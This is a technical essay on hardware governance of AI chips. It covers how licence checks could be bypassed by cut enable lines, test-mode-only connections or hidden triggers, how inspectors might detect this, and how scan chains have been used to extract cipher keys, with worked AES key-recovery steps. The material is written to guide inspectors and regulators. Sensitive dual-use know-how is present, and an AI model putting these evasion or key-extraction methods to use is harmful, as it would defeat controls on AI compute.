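Software could produce the correct response. Subtracting one from a number is one of the simplest operations for a processor, and AI chips contain small processors for housekeeping. These could even reproduce the result of a full self-test. Simulating a block of 10,000 gates through 10,000 patterns takes 100 million gate evaluations. A 64-bit processor can handle 64 patterns at once, so it needs about 1.6 million operations, or a couple of milliseconds at one gigahertz. A designer could hide such a simulator in the firmware and connect the test access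 to it.

Timing gives only limited protection against a faked response. An inspector can require the licence counter to run a clock cycle at full speed, in about a nanosecond, but sees the result only after shifting it out. At 20 million cycles a second, shifting out nine bits takes 450 nanoseconds, long enough for a housekeeping processor to do the subtraction many times. The inspector would need an immediate sign of the result, such as a pin that changes during the same full-speed cycle.

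How much a correct response proves depends heavily on who is suspected of cheating. A foundry that must limit its changes to a few hundred transistors and can't predict the test inputs has almost no way to pass without building the circuit properly. An owner who can change only the firmware could simulate the circuit, but would also have to redirect the test signals to the simulator, which is difficult if they enter through the chip's own pins and pass through hardware that the firmware can't reconfigure. The designer could do both, but could more simply include a complete spare licence check that responds correctly to every test and controls nothing.

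## Whether a circuit that passes in test mode controls the chip in normal use

Tests of a licence check examine only the check itself, but its ability to stop the chip depends on how it connects to the rest of the circuitry.

A governance circuit is in force if, in normal mode, the chip never does work while the circuit forbids it, whatever inputs the owner supplies and whichever route a job takes. For the licence counter from the section on scan chains, this means no job runs while the compute-enable line, E, is 0.

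An inspector can check that the circuit is present and correct by directly testing its few thousand gates. Whether it is in force also depends on the rest of the chip, because a single way of starting a job that bypasses the circuit is enough to defeat it. A circuit can also be in force without being correct. A counter that runs down at half the legal rate does not comply with the law, but it is in force as long as the chip stops when the counter reaches zero.

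In the three examples below, the compute unit starts a job when *run* is 1, and a flip-flop called R records the value of *run* at each tick:

run = request AND E

### A counter whose output leads nowhere

Suppose the foundry cuts the wire between E and the compute unit and fixes the far end at 1. The counter still counts down and E still drops to 0 at the right moment, but *run* now follows *request*. Every scan test and self-test of the counter passes, because both kinds of test read E from its flip-flop, before the cut.

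A scan pattern that covers both sides of the wire reveals the cut. The inspector loads 0 into E and 1 into *request*, applies one clock tick and reads R, which should be 0 but is 1. The pattern software looks for a test like this automatically, because the wire is in the reference netlist and "stuck at 1" at its far end is therefore on the fault list.

The test patterns must cover the wires between blocks. If the supplier of the licence check wrote patterns for that block alone, they don't test the wires leaving it. The IEEE 1500 wrapper, which isolates a block for testing, has a separate mode for testing the connections outside the block, and the inspector has to run that too. An enable line may split into a hundred branches that lead to different parts of the chip. Cutting one branch would leave about a hundredth of the chip running without a licence, so the inspector needs a pattern for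 each branch.

If the designer left the wire out of the reference netlist, the software's expected value for R is 1, so the chip passes. Someone reading the netlist would notice that E leads nowhere. Without the netlist, the inspector would have to run the chip normally and see whether it stops.

### A connection that exists only during the test

A more careful designer keeps the wire but makes it work only while someone is testing the chip. A scan test typically uses two control signals. One switches the flip-flops between shifting and capturing, and drops to 0 for the capture tick. The other, here called T, tells the whole chip that it is in test mode and stays at 1 throughout. The designer uses T:

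run = request AND (E OR NOT T)

This circuit is correct when T is 1, but when T is 0 the bracket is always 1 and the licence has no effect. Every scan pattern passes, including the one that exposed the cut wire, and random patterns or a new starting value for the self-test don't reveal the problem either. The pattern software holds T at 1, so it can't produce a pattern that shows what the gate does when T is 0. If the designer had used the other signal, the capture tick would have revealed the problem.

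A reviewer could find the extra gate in the netlist but might not find it suspicious, because an honest design could contain a similar one. If E switches off the compute unit's clock when it is 0, the scan chain through that unit also stops shifting, so an honest designer would add a gate that keeps the clock running during the test. A gate that lifts the restriction in normal mode instead may differ from this one by a single inverter.

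One way to catch the trick electrically is to run the chip in normal mode until its licence runs out, stop the clock, and only then switch to test mode and shift out the contents of the flip-flops. If E is 0 and R is 1, the chip started a job that it should have refused. Engineers use similar snapshots to debug chips. But many chips erase their flip-flops when they change mode, so that nobody can read secret keys this way.

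### A hidden override

In the third example the licence check is connected in both modes, but the chip also has the hidden bypass from the first section, which waits for a particular 64-bit word to pass through some register:

run = request AND (E OR match)

The owner sends the word after the licence expires, and *match* becomes 1.

If the foundry added the override, *match* isn't in the reference netlist, so the pattern software never tries to make it 1. The patterns could set it off by accident, but Dupuis and colleagues show how easily a foundry can avoid that. In their example, an AND gate receives its two inputs from two trees of OR gates. The input pairs 01, 10 and 11 expose every stuck-at fault in the AND gate, so the patterns need never apply 00. The foundry adds a single gate that outputs 1 only for 00. If each tree has 32 inputs, this gate responds only when 64 bits are all 0, which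 the owner can easily arrange. (Testers might try all 0s anyway, so a careful foundry would spend a few more gates on a less obvious word.)

If a trigger is k bits long, the chance that N random patterns will hit it is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ. The table gives the chance for a trillion (10¹²) patterns:

| Length of trigger | Chance of hitting it |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | Practically certain |
| 40 bits | 60 per cent |
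| 48 bits | 0.4 per cent |
| 64 bits | About 5 in 100 million |
| 128 bits | About 3 in 10²⁷ |

On Tahoori's example chip, where each self-test pattern takes 201 clock cycles at 100 megahertz, running a trillion patterns would take 23 days. Running enough patterns for an even chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger would take about 800,000 years.

Researchers have tried to improve on random patterns by guessing which wires a saboteur would use. Dupuis and colleagues calculate that 100 wires give more than four million combinations of two to four wires, so several methods consider only wires that rarely take one of their two values. But when Dupuis and colleagues built triggers from pairs of easily controlled wires in three public benchmark circuits, about 2.5 per cent could fire but never did in a million random patterns. Because a saboteur needs only one such combination, an inspector would have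 to cover them all.

A trigger can also be several words that must arrive in order, with a few extra flip-flops to count them. The foundry would leave these flip-flops off the scan chain. In their 2018 survey, Dupuis and colleagues found no method of choosing test patterns that could handle such triggers in general. They suggested that these triggers would be large enough to show up in measurements such as power consumption. This is plausible for a small circuit, but much less so for an AI chip. One power or timing method they describe needs no clean chip for comparison, but it detects only changes that add more than 0.4 per cent to the gate count.

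### Finding an override without setting it off

If the designer put the override in the reference netlist, the inspector doesn't have to guess the word. Software can trace the wires backwards from *run* and list every flip-flop that can affect it at the next tick. The list should contain only *request* and E, but the override adds the register's 64 flip-flops, and the inspector would then ask the designer why they are there. This works well for one gate, but the inspector has to know which circuits can start a job and repeat the check for each of them.

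An override that the foundry added may slow the enable line slightly, even while dormant. Tehranipoor (2015), in *Design-for-Hardware-Trust Techniques, Detection Strategies and Metrics for Hardware Trojans*, a report to the US Army Research Office, simulated this effect in an older, 90-nanometre process. Inserting a gate close to a wire increased the delay along one path through the circuit from 848 to 887 picoseconds. Inserting a gate with long connections added 198 picoseconds to a path that had taken 1,079. Even a gate that only reads a wire's signal, as a trigger does, added between 30 and 189 picoseconds, depending on its distance from the wire.

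To measure such delays, the tester repeats a pattern at increasing clock speeds and records the speed at which the output is first wrong. This requires no extra circuitry, and the tester doesn't have to know the trigger.

It is hard to decide what counts as too slow, because manufacturing variation makes individual chips differ in speed. The inspector therefore needs a golden chip, one known to be unaltered, for comparison, and Dupuis and colleagues write that simulation can't replace it. If the foundry put the override in the masks, every chip in the run has it. A delay test might therefore catch a foundry that altered only some of the chips, but it would probably miss one that altered all of them.

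### Withdrawing the licence

The direct way to find out whether a licence check is in force is to let the licence run out while the chip is working. An inspection could go like this:

1. The inspector starts the chip in normal mode, in an ordinary server and with the firmware that customers use.
2. The authority issues a licence for ten minutes of work, and the chip begins a job whose results the inspector can check.
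3. After ten minutes the authority doesn't renew the licence. The results should stop, and the chip's power consumption should fall.
4. The inspector tries to get the chip going again by restarting it, sending the old licence a second time, loading earlier firmware and giving it other kinds of job.
5. The authority issues a new licence. If the chip resumes work, it probably stopped because of the licence and not because of a crash.

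This exposes both the cut wire and the connection that works only in test mode. It requires no scan access, netlist or cooperation from the designer, and it tests the whole path from the licence message to the compute units. It would also catch an overlooked alternative route, such as a second scheduler that never checks E, if one of the jobs uses that route.

Measuring the power from outside is useful because the software that reports progress may belong to the owner. But if one branch in a hundred ignores the licence, the chip will use about as much power as an idle one while still finishing a small amount of work. The inspector should therefore also check that output falls to zero.

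Another advantage of normal mode over scan testing is that far more data passes through the chip. An Nvidia H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, or some 420 billion 64-bit words. If a trigger watched that traffic and the chip could still copy data without a licence, random data would set off a 64-bit trigger after about 17 months on average, or about a day with 500 chips. A saboteur who expected such a test could easily defeat it by using a 128-bit trigger, which needs only about 64 more gates.

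### Recognising the test, or the owner

A chip may also behave well only when it is being inspected, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software relied on signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

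Firmware could detect an inspection from signs such as an active JTAG port, an unusually short licence, or a test program that no customer would run. Inspectors could remove most of these signs by letting an ordinary licence lapse without warning while the chip runs the owner's own jobs in the owner's data centre.

But a hidden override is harder to expose than Volkswagen's software. Volkswagen's drivers didn't know about the cheat, so the software had to break the rules by default and comply only when it detected a test. If the owner of an AI chip knows about the override, the chip can enforce the licence by default until the owner enters a secret code. No test will expose the override, however realistic, because the inspector doesn't know the code.

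But the owner has to use the override to benefit from it, and this can leave traces, such as higher power use. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each draw up to 700 watts, and the authority has licensed half of them. The licensed chips can draw at most 3.5 megawatts, and the others should draw only idle power. If the total is close to 7 megawatts, some chips are working without a licence. This check doesn't require knowing how the override works, but it could miss an owner who ran only a few unlicensed chips, because their power use could be hidden by normal variation.

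### Filling the spare space with testable gates

A hidden override made of extra gates needs space on the chip, and ordinary chips have some to spare. Layout software leaves small gaps between gates to make room for wires, then fills the gaps with filler cells. These have no logical function, though some help steady the supply voltage. A foundry can replace filler cells with its own gates without moving anything else.

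Xiao and Tehranipoor (2013), in *BISA*, proposed filling the gaps with working gates instead. They called the method built-in self-authentication, or BISA. It works as follows:

1. After the software has placed the chip's own gates, a program lists the gaps and fills them with small standard gates until not even the smallest fits.
2. The program connects the new gates into blocks shaped like trees, in which each gate feeds only one other. If all the inputs are independent, every stuck-at fault in such a tree has a pattern that exposes it.
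3. The tester runs a logic self-test on the blocks and compares the signature with the one from simulation.

If the foundry removes some of these gates to make room for an override, the signature should change. As in the keyed self-test, the tester can vary the starting value. Accidental defects also change the signature, but they differ from chip to chip. Tehranipoor and Xiao (2014) point out in their patent application, *Methods And Systems For Preventing Hardware Trojan Insertion*, that a deliberate change would give many chips the same wrong signature.

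Tehranipoor's report to the army covers 15 public designs. On three large designs made up of several blocks, 30,000 random patterns detected all the modelled stuck-at faults in the added gates. On three smaller ones, 50,000 patterns detected about 98 per cent, and the remaining faults needed particular patterns that rarely occur at random. In these tests, the program had fitted the registers to the available space. With registers designed before the layout, coverage was around 95 per cent, but below 80 per cent for an AES circuit.

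The overhead was low. The added gates occupy space that would otherwise be wasted, and the chip needs one more input pin. Tehranipoor simulated the 200 slowest paths in one design with and without the added gates, and the largest increase in delay was under 2 per cent. The test time given in the report's summary, less than a microsecond, is too optimistic. At the 20 million clock ticks a second given elsewhere in the report, 30,000 patterns take 1.5 milliseconds, which is still quick.

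The number of added gates can be considerable. The patent application gives 64,728 for a processor of 545,836 gates, or about 12 per cent.

### What the filling leaves open

An intact filling is evidence that the foundry didn't put anything in the gaps, but not that the licence check is in force. The added gates have no connection to the chip's own circuits and stay idle in normal mode, so a chip with a cut enable line would still return the right signature. BISA also assumes an honest designer, since whoever adds the filling could add an override too. Nor would filling the gaps prevent sabotage like the dopant-level change to the random number generator, which needed no extra space.

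Tehranipoor acknowledges that BISA doesn't address a foundry that redesigns the original circuit to make room. Some libraries contain complex gates that take up less space than the simple ones they replace. In one library, such a gate occupies 11.98 square micrometres, against 14.74 for the separate AND and OR gates. The saving is half the area of the smallest NAND gate, so two such replacements close together could make room for one gate. A single gate was enough for the trigger in Dupuis's example. Rearranging the original circuit would also change its timing, which Tehranipoor expects other tests to detect, but those tests also need a clean chip for comparison.

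*Hardware Trust through Layout Filling* (Ba, Dupuis and colleagues, 2016) reports that filling a layout completely is mostly impossible in practice, because the added gates need wires too and there isn't enough room for the wires. Flip-flops are especially hard to fit because they are large. In medium-sized chips whose original gates already take up about 85 per cent of the space, no gap is big enough for one, and the registers that would test the filling can't be built without them.

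They first filled the most useful gaps, those near wires whose signals arrive with time to spare, where a foundry could attach a trigger without noticeably slowing the chip. They also replaced the pattern generator and signature register with simple shift registers, which need less space. On six designs in a 65-nanometre process, the gates took up between 87 and 95 per cent of the space, but leakage, the power that gates consume even when idle, rose by between 1 and 64 per cent. The largest increases were on small designs, and the increase for the AES circuit was 10 per cent or less. Even the smaller increases would matter to the owner of thousands of chips.

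Setting priorities in this way suits a governance circuit, because the inspectorate knows which wires matter. It could require dense filling around the licence check and along the enable line, and accept ordinary filler cells elsewhere. An override has to connect to the enable line or to something after it, although its trigger could sit some distance away, with a longer and slower connection.

Another variant tries to stop the foundry from finding out which gates belong to the filling. In *Efficient and Secure Split Manufacturing via Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication*, Xiao, Forte and Tehranipoor note that a foundry could start at the pin that selects the test and trace the wires to the registers and then to the added gates. They therefore connect about 5 per cent of the filling's inputs to the original circuit, so that the two look like one design. They also split manufacturing between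 an advanced foundry, which makes the transistors and lower wiring layers, and a trusted foundry, which may use older equipment and adds the upper layers, including the wires that would reveal the registers. For one design, before the researchers connected the filling to the original circuit, 50,000 random patterns detected 99.81 per cent of modelled faults in the filling, and 100,000 detected 99.97 per cent. The connections lowered coverage because the original circuit holds those inputs constant during a run. Repeating the test with the original circuit in different states recovered some of the lost coverage.

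Dupuis and colleagues are sceptical of splitting a chip's manufacture between two foundries. It requires a second, more expensive foundry that can align its layers precisely with those of the first. They also cite research in which an attacker at the first foundry could guess most of the missing connections. For a mandated circuit, the parties to a treaty would also have to agree on which foundry to trust.

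## How scan chains have been used to extract keys

Electrical checks work better when the tester can reach more of the chip. But the owner of an AI chip can use the same access to read its secrets, and a location-verification key is an obvious target.

If the register that holds a key is on a scan chain, a tester can shift the key out with everything else, without any code-breaking. *Secure Scan*, by Yang, Wu and Karri, cites a 2002 guide to testing satellite television equipment as evidence that people could read the decryption keys of several types of receiver through the JTAG port and watch channels they hadn't paid for. Designers can prevent this by leaving the key register off the chain, but Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can still work out the key if the registers that hold the cipher's intermediate results are on it.

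### What one round of a cipher reveals

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts 16 bytes in ten rounds. In each round, the chip replaces every byte using a lookup table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and XORs the result with a round key derived from the main key. After ten rounds, every output bit depends on every bit of the input and the key, and nobody knows a much faster way to find the key than trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

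After one round, changing one input byte affects only four of the 16 output bytes, and how they change depends on only one byte of the key. An attacker who can see the state after one round can therefore work out the key a byte at a time. This leaves 4,096 values to try, 256 for each of the 16 bytes, instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. Scan chains let the attacker read this state because many chips compute one round per clock tick and a tester can stop the chip after any tick.

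*Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Data Encryption Standard* (Yang, Wu and Karri, 2004) described the first published attack of this kind, on DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. The attacker loads pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit, runs the chip briefly in normal mode, then switches to test mode and compares the bits that come out of the scan chain. The bits that differ must belong to the cipher, which shows where its registers are on the chain. Three more inputs are then enough to find the key.

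So few inputs are enough because a round of DES uses its 48 key bits in eight groups of six, each with its own substitution box that turns six bits into four. Each four-bit output comes from four of the 64 possible six-bit inputs, so seeing one output leaves four candidates for each group, and further inputs eliminate the wrong ones. The first round doesn't use the other eight key bits, but there are only 256 combinations of these to try. Li and colleagues write in their survey that the attack retrieved the key stored in a chip, but the attack was a simulation.

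### Finding one byte of an AES key

The AES design in *Secure Scan* is harder to attack. In its first clock tick, the chip combines the input with the main key, carries out the first round, adds the next round key and stores the result in a 128-bit register called R. (If it stored the result of the first step alone, one reading would reveal the whole key, because the attacker knows the input.) R is on the scan chain and the key registers are not. The attacker knows how AES works but not the order of the cells, and finds the relevant ones as follows:

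1. The attacker resets the chip, gives it an input, runs it for one tick in normal mode, switches to test mode and reads out the chain.
2. The attacker repeats this with one input byte changed. Any bit that differs belongs to the 32 cells of R that this byte affects.
3. The attacker tries more values of the same byte until all 32 cells have shown up.

In a software simulation, the third step took six inputs on average and 15 at most. The attacker still doesn't know which of the 32 cells holds which bit, but the rest of the attack only requires counting how many cells change.

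To find the key byte, the attacker uses pairs of inputs in which the chosen byte is an even number and the odd number after it, such as 80 and 81. The second round key flips the same cells in both results, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them. The number of differing cells then depends only on the two values that enter the substitution table. It lies between 7 and 25, and four of the possible counts each identify a single pair of values:

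| Cells that differ | Values entering the table |
|---|---|
| 9 | 226 and 227 |
| 12 | 242 and 243 |
| 23 | 122 and 123 |
| 24 | 130 and 131 |

Suppose the key byte is 178. Its exclusive-or with 80 and 81 gives 226 and 227, which the AES table replaces with 152 and 17. These differ in three bits. The mixing step spreads the difference over four bytes, in which two, three, three and one bits differ, nine in all. The attacker sees nine cells change, looks up nine in a table of such counts, and finds 226 and 227. Reversing the exclusive-or with 80 gives 178 and 179, so the key byte must be one of these. If the count is not in the table, the attacker tries another pair of inputs.

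Two candidates for each of the 16 key bytes leave 65,536 possible keys (Das, 2013, *Differential Scan-Based Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*). A computer can check them all against one known encryption almost immediately.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the whole attack takes 544 inputs on average, with 24 to find the cells and 32 for each key byte. This looks like an undercount, because they expect to need an average of 32 pairs per byte, and each pair takes two inputs. Counting both gives 1,048. Even then, reading out the results takes about a twentieth of a second on a chain of 1,000 cells running at 20 million clock cycles a second.

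A working chip also contains many flip-flops that have nothing to do with the cipher. They drop out of the comparison if they hold the same values in both readings, which Das lists among the assumptions of the attack. The attacker must also control the signal that switches modes and know when the first round ends. On an AI chip with many clocks and random number generators, it would be difficult to put the whole chip in the same starting state twice. But the networks that let an inspector test one core at a time would also help an attacker.

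This is no longer specialist knowledge. Pearce (2026) teaches the two-step attack to students at the University of New South Wales in *COMP6420 2026T1 Week3 Scan Attacks*. Pearce assumes that the attacker knows how many flip-flops the circuit has and possibly its netlist.

### Keys that sign

A chip that proves its location normally uses a public-key method such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. These methods are vulnerable in a different way, because the chip processes the private key one bit at a time.

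To sign with RSA, the chip raises a number derived from the message to the power of the private key. In the simplest method, it squares an intermediate result for every key bit and, if the bit is 1, also multiplies the result by the message number. Das identifies the register that stores this intermediate result as the attacker's target. An attacker who knows the first few key bits can calculate what the register would hold next if the following bit were 0 and if it were 1, then compare both values with the scan chain's output. Recovering a 2,048-bit key this way takes about 2,048 such decisions. Elliptic-curve methods work similarly with points on a curve, and the register that holds the current point leaks in the same way.

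Das found that blinding, which designers add to defeat statistical analysis of a chip's power consumption, also defeats scan attacks. Blinding mixes fresh random numbers into the calculation. Das also found that protections against simpler power measurements and against deliberately induced errors did not stop scan attacks.

ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signing method, is partly protected because the number the chip processes bit by bit is random and new for each signature, so an attacker can't combine readings from several signatures. But if a single reading captures that whole number, the attacker can calculate the private key with simple arithmetic, so designers should keep the random number off the scan chains too.

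### Erasing the registers

The simplest defence is to disconnect the scan chains after the factory test. Das objects that this also prevents later testing and that some television decoders receive firmware updates through a JTAG port connected to the chains. The test specialist Erik Jan Marinissen argued in *Scan design called portal for hackers*, an October 2004 EE Times report reposted by Design & Reuse, that proper control of a chip's lifecycle would keep test features out of use whenever secrets were in use.

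Other designers tried to keep the scan chains but clear the secrets from them. The attacks on DES and AES switch the chip from normal mode to test mode while its registers still hold an intermediate result, so a chip can defeat them by resetting its flip-flops at every such switch. *ScanSAT* reports that many Intel chips do this.

Attackers responded by staying in test mode. As Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker shifts the input directly into the cipher's registers through the scan chain, runs the cipher with a capture tick, and shifts the result out. The chip never changes mode, so it doesn't reset. The attacker also has to work out which cells feed the cipher, but the rest of the analysis is the same. Researchers have published at least seven such attacks on AES designs.

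Erasing the registers is therefore a poor choice for an inspector, because it rules out the snapshot test for whether a licence check is in force without protecting the key from someone who stays in test mode.

The test-mode attack works only if the cipher can use the real key while the chip is in test mode. A design that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2005 prevents this by putting a second register, the mirror key register, between the stored key and the cipher. During testing, the mirror register holds whatever value the tester shifts in. The chip loads the real key only after it has entered a secure mode in which scan doesn't work, and it stays in that mode until it is switched off. The design added 412 gates to an AES circuit of 31,234, or 1.3 per cent. The variant with the highest overhead, which needed eleven mirror registers, added 1.6 per cent.

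This is a reasonable compromise for a location-verification key store. An inspector could run a full scan test on the signing circuit with a dummy key, then restart the chip and have it sign a random number with the real one. The two tests wouldn't prove that the same circuit was used both times. The protection also relies on a few control signals, and an attacker who could force one to the wrong value, for instance with a voltage glitch, might read the key. Yang and colleagues suggested putting several switches in a row so that a single error would not expose the key.

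### Hiding behind compression

Designers hoped that test compression would protect keys at no extra cost. A compactor disrupts the counting method because when two changed cells feed the same output bit, their changes cancel.

Das describes an attack that avoids the problem. The attacker guesses a key byte and calculates pairs of input bytes whose substitution table outputs will differ in one chosen bit if the guess is right. The later steps (the rearranging, the mixing, the second round key and the compactor) combine bits only by exclusive-or, so the same input difference always produces the same output difference, whatever the other data. Every pair therefore changes the same output bits if the guess is right, while the changes vary from pair to pair if it is wrong.

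The attacker needs only one output bit that the chosen difference affects. A wrong guess has roughly an even chance of matching the pattern on each new pair, so only about one wrong guess in a million would match all of 20 pairs. A byte has only 256 values, so the attacker can record the output for each value once and then test the guesses on a computer. At that rate, the whole 16-byte key would take 4,096 readings. The attacker has to keep the test settings the same throughout, including any masks that hide unpredictable cells.

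Li and colleagues describe another approach that doesn't require knowing which cell is which. The attacker simulates the cipher with a guessed key byte, records the value of one particular bit for each of, say, 40 inputs, and looks for the same sequence of 40 values in the bits from the chip. If the chain has 1,000 cells, the chance that any of the 255 wrong guesses produces a match by chance is less than one in a million. Researchers have used this approach on DES, AES and RSA designs, in some cases with compactors and masking in place.

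A self-test compresses the chip's responses much more heavily, which helps protect the key. Das concludes that a signature register is safe against scan attacks as long as the attacker can read only the final signature.

### Secret inverters and shuffled chains

Designers can try to make the chain's contents unintelligible to attackers who read it. In flipped scan, the designer puts inverters between randomly chosen cells and keeps their positions secret. Li and colleagues explain that this failed because an attacker can find the inverters by resetting the chip so that every cell holds 0 and then reading out the chain. If six cells come out as 000111, there is an inverter between the third and fourth. Once the attacker has found all the inverters, they can correct every later reading.

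The next proposal replaced the inverters with exclusive-or gates that mix in neighbouring bits. Other researchers showed how to locate these gates and offered an improved version, which another group broke. That group proposed random gates controlled by a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. As of Li and colleagues' 2019 survey, nobody had claimed to break this design or another whose cells mix in their own earlier values.

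The security of these schemes depends heavily on whether the attacker has the netlist. *ScanSAT*, from the same year, classes the design with cells that mix in earlier values as vulnerable to anyone who has reverse-engineered the chip, because the netlist shows where the extra parts are. An inspector of a governance circuit should assume that the attacker has the netlist, because the foundry has the layout and a state that wants to run smuggled chips can afford to photograph a few of them layer by layer.

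Later schemes allowed for this by keeping only a key secret. In scan locking, the designer inserts exclusive-or gates in the chain, each controlled by one bit of the key. A gate flips the bits passing through it only if its key bit is 1. Scan scrambling uses the key to change the order in which pieces of the chain connect.

### Turning the lock into a puzzle

The answer to scan locking came from a related field. Logic locking adds key-controlled gates to a chip's ordinary circuits, so that a foundry that copies the layout or makes extra chips can't get them to work without the key. In 2015 Subramanyan and colleagues published an attack on logic locking that uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a large set of logical conditions. The attacker needs the locked netlist and one working chip, and goes through these steps:

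1. The solver looks for an input to which two keys that are still possible would give different responses.
2. The attacker applies this input to the working chip and records the response.
3. The solver rules out every key that would have given a different response.
4. The attacker repeats the process until no input can separate the remaining keys.

This works when a response depends on one tick of the chip's logic, but scan locking transforms the data over the hundreds of ticks needed to shift a pattern through. *ScanSAT* shows that this difference, which designers had counted on for protection, doesn't stop the attack. Each bit passes through a fixed set of key-controlled gates on its way to its cell, and each response passes through another fixed set on its way out. The attacker can therefore replace the whole shifting process with a few gates on either side of the ordinary logic and give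 that model to the solver.

The licence counter from the section on scan chains is a small example. Its chain runs from c7 down to c0 and then to the compute-enable flip-flop E. Suppose one key-controlled gate sits between c4 and c3, and the attacker shifts in nine 0s. If the key bit is 0, the counter starts at 0 and stays there, and nine 0s come out. If the key bit is 1, the gate flips the bits bound for c3 to c0 and E, so the counter starts at 15 and goes to 14 while E stays at 1. The gate then flips the bits from c7 to c4 on the way out, so the attacker reads 11111110 for the counter and 1 for E. This one input determines the key bit. With 128 key bits, nobody could simulate every possible key, so the solver chooses the inputs that rule out the most keys.

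The attack succeeded on all four public benchmark circuits, the largest of which had 6,642 flip-flops and 231,320 gates. It recovered a fixed 128-bit key using between one and 19 inputs, in nine seconds to eight hours on one processor core. It also broke scrambling with a 64-bit key in at most eight and a half hours. All the circuits were software models, including the "working chip" that the solver queried. The imaginary AI chip with 10 billion gates is more than 40,000 times the size of the largest circuit, though an attacker who could access one core's scan chains separately would face a much smaller problem.

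Designers had also proposed changing the key during the test, sometimes after every pattern. A linear-feedback shift register generates the keys from a secret starting value, the seed. Each key bit is the exclusive-or of some of the seed bits, so *ScanSAT* solves for the seed directly. It recovered all 128 bits in 18 of 20 cases with compression ratios up to 16. It ran out of time in the other two, with two bits missing in one and nine in the other. An attacker could find the missing bits by trying at most 512 combinations.

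Other researchers disagree about how weak the changing keys are. Wu, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues (2025) report in *Protecting Dynamically Obfuscated Scan Chain Architecture from DOSCrack* that an earlier solver-based attack on this design was abandoned after 20 days. That attack copied the circuit once for every clock tick, which quickly makes the problem too large for a solver. This probably explains much of the difference.

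The DOSCrack attack feeds random bits through the chains, writes each output bit as an equation in the unknown seed bits, and groups similar candidate keys so that it can discard many at once. It needs the netlist of the protection circuit, but no knowledge of what the rest of the chip does.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a remedy that replaces the linear register with a nonlinear one based on Trivium, a published cipher, so that the equations no longer stay simple. DOSCrack did not succeed within its ten-day limit when seeds were longer than 32 bits. This shows that the change defeats this attack, but the history of flipped scan suggests waiting for other groups to try breaking the new design.

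*ScanSAT* lists self-test and full encryption of the data entering and leaving the chains, using a proven cipher, among the resistant defences. Encryption is expensive because it requires dedicated cipher circuits on the chip, but the added cost would be small for an AI chip with billions of gates. It would let a tester with the right key read all the scan data, which would look like noise to anyone else.

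### Recovering a locked or secret design

Open scan also makes it easier to find out how a chip works. Someone without the netlist can flip one flip-flop at a time, see which others change after a clock tick, and map which parts of the chip influence which. They can recover the whole function of a small block by trying every state. The eight-bit licence counter has 256 possible values, so 256 scan patterns show what it does from each. The same method won't reveal a hidden override triggered by one 64-bit word, so it helps someone copying a design more than an inspector looking for a cheat.

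The solver needs scan access to query a locked design efficiently. *ScanSAT* describes an attack that uses only a chip's ordinary pins. That attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time on 32-bit keys, and often recovered only part of the key. With scan access, the solver handled 128-bit keys on much larger circuits.

Blocking the scan chain's output whenever the key is in the chip does not always protect the key. One such design keeps the key in special cells and disables scan output after any switch out of normal mode. *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?* (Limaye, Sengupta and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that defeats this design, because testers can still shift data in and read the chip's ordinary output pins. The attack moves a key bit along the chain to a cell that affects one of those pins, with the surrounding cells set so that the pin shows the bit's value.

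On benchmark circuits, the attack recovered about 95 per cent of the key bits on average. For a 128-bit key, that would leave about six bits unknown, and an attacker who knew which bits were missing could guess them. To fix this, Limaye and colleagues propose disabling shifting in both directions while the key is present. Their fix added about 1.7 per cent to the chip area, compared with 5.2 per cent for the design they broke.

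A regulator might want to lock a governance circuit so that the foundry can't tell what the licence check does and would find it harder to add an override in the right place. But the foundry has the netlist and can buy a finished chip on the open market. If that chip has open scan, the foundry can recover the key and design a better override for the next production run. Security therefore shouldn't depend on keeping the design secret, and inspectors need the netlist anyway. It is reasonable to keep the keys that identify individual chips secret, because nobody else needs to know them.

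### What a copied key is worth

Reading out a licence check does little harm, because to verify a licence the chip needs only the authority's public key, which anyone may see. The danger with this check is that an owner could write a larger number into the counter.

A location-verification key is no longer reliable once an attacker has read it, because a computer near the trusted server can then use it to answer for a chip in a forbidden country. The server's fresh random numbers don't prevent this, since the computer can sign them with the same key. Some chips encrypt the private key in storage with AES, but this adds little protection if the attacker can extract the AES key through the scan chains.

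A scan attack leaves the chip working, so an owner could repeat it on a whole fleet. On the imaginary chip with 10 billion gates, 1,048 uncompressed readings of the chains take 28 minutes. With ten sets of equipment, the owner could attack 10,000 chips in under three weeks. If every chip of a model held the same key, the owner would have to attack only one. A regulator should therefore require that each chip has its own key and that no scan chain can reach either the key or the cipher's working registers while the real key is in use.

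Owners have reason to want the same protection from inspectors. Anyone who copies a chip's key during an inspection could later use it to answer a server in a forbidden country, making it look as though the chip had been smuggled there when it had never left its data centre.

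## How test and debug ports have been used to get round protections

Someone who copies a chip's location-verification key can impersonate the chip, but the chip still works as designed. Test access can also let someone change the data a chip holds or skip a check that the chip would normally make. Such tampering is the greater danger for a licence check, which has no secret worth stealing.

A tester who can shift 00000001 into the eight-bit licence counter to see whether the chip stops can also shift in 11111111, which gives the chip permission for another 255 units of work. The authority's signature doesn't prevent this, because the chip checks signatures only on licences that arrive as messages.

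Researchers and attackers have done comparable things to commercial chips, using access that the makers apparently meant only for themselves.

### A factory entrance in a locked chip

Actel's ProASIC3 is a reconfigurable chip that a customer turns into a particular circuit by loading a configuration. The configuration is stored in flash memory on the chip, so a rival can't copy it from elsewhere on the board. Actel sold the chip to military and industrial customers as especially secure, and claimed in its documents that configuration files "cannot be read back via JTAG or any other method".

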